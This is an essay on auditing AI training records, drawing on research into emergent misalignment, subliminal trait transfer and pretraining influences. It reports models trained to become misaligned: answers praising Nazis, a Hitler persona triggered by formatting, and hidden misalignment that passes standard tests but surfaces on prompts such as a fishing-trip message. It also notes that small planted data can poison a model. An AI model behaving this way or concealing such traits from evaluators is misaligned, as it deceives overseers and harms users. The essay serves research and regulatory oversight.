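The line that worked best against emergent misalignment when added to training examples was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Models trained on insecure code with this line still wrote insecure code, but they rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. An auditor who found the line in thousands of training examples would probably be alarmed, even though the developer had added it to make the model safer. If the record contained only the users' requests and the assistant's answers, the auditor would miss the line and expect a more dangerous model than the developer got.

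Where the developer puts an idea also matters. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes models that learn to cheat for reward and become misaligned as a result. Instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable kept their misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Synthetic documents presenting the same idea did not protect the models, although they came to express the belief. If the developer recorded only "we taught the model that this behaviour was acceptable", the record would fit both cases.

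Inoculation can also leave behind misalignment that a later prompt can trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" line, and found that harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring the misalignment back. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1.

Suppose a developer trained its assistant on demonstrations of advising bereaved users to see a therapist. If each prompt included the line "This user has asked for a referral", the assistant might learn to give referrals on request, but without that line it might learn to give them to everyone. The developer should therefore save the full text the model saw in training, including any instructions that software inserted at the last moment.

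### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some training data carries a trait that people can't find by reading it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data that has nothing to do with the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Their experiment works like this:

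1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love something, such as pandas.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. A filter rejects anything except properly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 lists.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on these lists without seeing the instruction about pandas.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

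The method also worked with politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving model's number lists from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. A stronger classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists could not tell them apart.

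Lineage can reveal this risk because it identifies the teacher, but the teacher's name isn't enough. The panda-loving teacher was an ordinary Qwen model given an unusual instruction, so "numbers generated by Qwen2.5-7B" would describe both its lists and the control lists. An auditor could distinguish them only by the teacher's saved prompt.

Cloud and colleagues had evidence that transfer required the teacher and student to have a common origin. Their mathematical explanation assumed that both models started from the same weights, and transfer failed when they didn't. If so, developers could have taken the easy precaution of using a teacher from another model family.

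Unfortunately, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a common origin helps but isn't necessary. They trained many small students on number lists from animal-loving teachers, and counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
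|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The student model became more likely to name the animal. Transfer between different models was usually weak, and the strongest cases in Pythia often involved so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. But a developer can't rule out the risk just because the teacher model comes from another company.

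Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Here, teachers with the same origin as the student had no consistent advantage. The student wrote all of the saved text, so an auditor who read it would learn nothing about the teacher's preferences.

The teacher's own training data can matter as well. Some of these teachers acquired a preference for bears from synthetic documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but they passed on much less of it. A developer that rents its teacher from another company will rarely have records of the teacher's training data.

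Researchers disagree about how much any of this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a very small model.

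Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, a model from Mistral. Some Qwen student models even became less likely to name an elephant, dog or tiger after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured that animal. None of these studies tested whether a tendency like recommending therapists would transfer.

The hypothetical developer should still consider this possibility. If a model that favours therapy wrote the assistant's spreadsheet demonstrations, the developer could have a different model rewrite them, then retrain the assistant and check whether the habit weakens. A developer who looked only at conversations about grief would have no reason to try this experiment.

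### Leanings from earlier training

A record of post-training can be complete and still leave out the main source of a value. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by pre-training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. More synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and more documents about badly behaved AI raised them. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them. Two developers with identical post-training records could therefore end up with assistants that behave differently.

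Reward models also have biases of their own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

The invented developer's 100,000 comparisons might therefore produce a reward model that strongly favours therapy from one base model and a more neutral one from another. The training manifest identifies the starting model by its hash, but nobody can infer the model's values from that. The developer could train a second reward model from a different base on the same comparisons, then compare the two models' scores. If only the first strongly favours therapy, the comparisons can't be the whole explanation.

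Earlier training may also help explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found features inside GPT-4o that became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening one of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text, this feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. They think the model learned to imitate such characters in pre-training, and that training on bad advice then led it to act like one.

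Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of similar features in open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same material did. If a misaligned model had learned about villains from novels and was then trained on bad advice, it would be hard to say which had caused its behaviour, and the misalignment may have needed both.

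Differences in earlier training may also affect which models are vulnerable to emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on different questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. A record of the fine-tuning data alone would omit that information.

### Dose, order and chance

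An investigator who knows every dataset may also need to know how the developer combined them, because the mix can affect the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000. For health advice, 25% was enough to cause misalignment, while for code it took 75%. They also warn that attackers can change a model's behaviour by planting much smaller amounts of data.

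Training a model on more bad data doesn't always make it behave worse. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat in different proportions. Average misalignment under a coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They repeated the training with six random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the order of the examples, and concluded that the pattern wasn't noise.

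The order of training matters because later data can suppress what earlier data taught. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A list of datasets that doesn't give their order could describe either the misaligned model or the repaired one.

A model's behaviour also depends on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code for 40 steps. In one run, the model had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 with no detectable misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. The training method can matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports another team's finding that LoRA brought out a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on the same data from the same starting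 weights did not.

These interactions make it difficult to divide up the blame. The invented developer found that its filter accounted for 15 points of the therapy habit. Suppose it also tests what happens when it samples conversations about grief and loneliness at the normal rate:

| | Extra weight on grief and loneliness | Normal weight |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 70% | 58% |
| Without the filter | 55% | 52% |

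The filter adds 15 points with the extra weight but only 6 without it. The extra weight adds 12 points with the filter but only 3 without it, because therapy won only half of the comparisons before the filter ran, which left little preference to amplify. Removing only the filter reduces the habit by 15 points and removing only the extra weight reduces it by 12, for a total of 27, but removing both reduces it by only 18. The developer can report all four results, but no single number is the filter's true share of the effect.

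Sometimes no single example contains the problem. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset of 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. One answer names Wagner as a favourite composer, which is innocent by itself, but together the answers point to Hitler. A model trained on them and 3,000 ordinary examples said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a test used the same distinctive formatting as the 90 answers. An investigator who scored each row separately might find nothing suspicious.

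Chance also affects a model's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an inoculation prompt, using different random seeds. When they told the models "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. In the subliminal experiments, Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. An explanation of a model's behaviour may therefore have to include chance, and the developer should save the seeds for generating data as well as those for training.

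### What records can still do

Records can be useful even when they don't explain a behaviour. A restaurant's temperature log can't identify the oyster that made a customer ill, but it can show that the fridge was off all weekend. Similarly, a training record may show that a developer skipped its own checks or ignored a reviewer's warning, even if nobody can connect that failure to a particular answer.

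Published research also affects what counts as careless. In early 2025, a developer could reasonably say it had no idea that training on insecure code might make a model praise Nazis. A developer that finds thousands of insecure answers in its training data today has much less excuse for not testing the model's behaviour more widely. To judge whether a developer was negligent, an investigator needs to know what the developer found, when, and what it did next.

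Records also let a developer run experiments that can explain a behaviour. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same and changed only the users' requests, which showed that the requests mattered. A developer that has lost its prompts, its seeds or the rows it deleted can't make comparisons like that. It may still be able to suppress the therapy habit with new training, but it won't know why the habit appeared and could easily cause it again in the next model.

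A record also leaves fewer suspects to test, which is valuable even if most of them turn out to be innocent.

### Testing behaviour instead

If the data predicts behaviour so poorly, there is a strong case for regulators to ignore it and test the finished model. Models harm people through their behaviour, whatever data they learned from. A rule against training on insecure code would have caught several models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study that never became misaligned, and missed the misaligned model that expressed a liking for recorder solos. Tests also let a developer keep its data secret.

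A test covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Only a tester who had seen the recipes would be likely to ask about fish.

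The researchers also went back to Betley's control dataset, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on it still had a misalignment rate of almost zero on the standard questions. But when they reworded those questions to sound like requests from a teacher, the rate rose to 7.1%, which the original tests had missed.

Asking more questions at random wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one in every 1,000 test questions sounds like a teacher's request, and the model misbehaves on 7.1% of those. The overall rate is then 0.0071%, so a regulator who asked 10,000 questions would have about a 51% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A tester who knew about the training data could ask 100 questions in a teacher's voice and expect about seven bad answers.

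Further training can hide a problem from ordinary tests without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which it passed the standard tests. When prompted to answer as Python code, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without that prompt. Even at that low rate, a model with a billion users would produce many misaligned answers if a small fraction of users wrote similar prompts.

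These researchers built their models to have hidden problems, so the results don't show how often commercial models have them. The effect also varied between models. GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even with the teacher's wording. Still, a regulator can't assume that a model has no hidden problems just because a test found none.

Looking inside the model might help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while behavioural tests still found no misalignment. But the researchers already knew what sort of misbehaviour to look for. Nobody has a comparable feature for every unwanted habit, and a regulator would need access to the model's internal workings to use one.

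Regulators should therefore rely mainly on tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, and let the testers see the training data before they choose their questions. The European Commission already has the power to do both. For the invented assistant, a tester who had read the filter's rule would know to include questions from people who have just lost someone and have already said they don't want to see a therapist.
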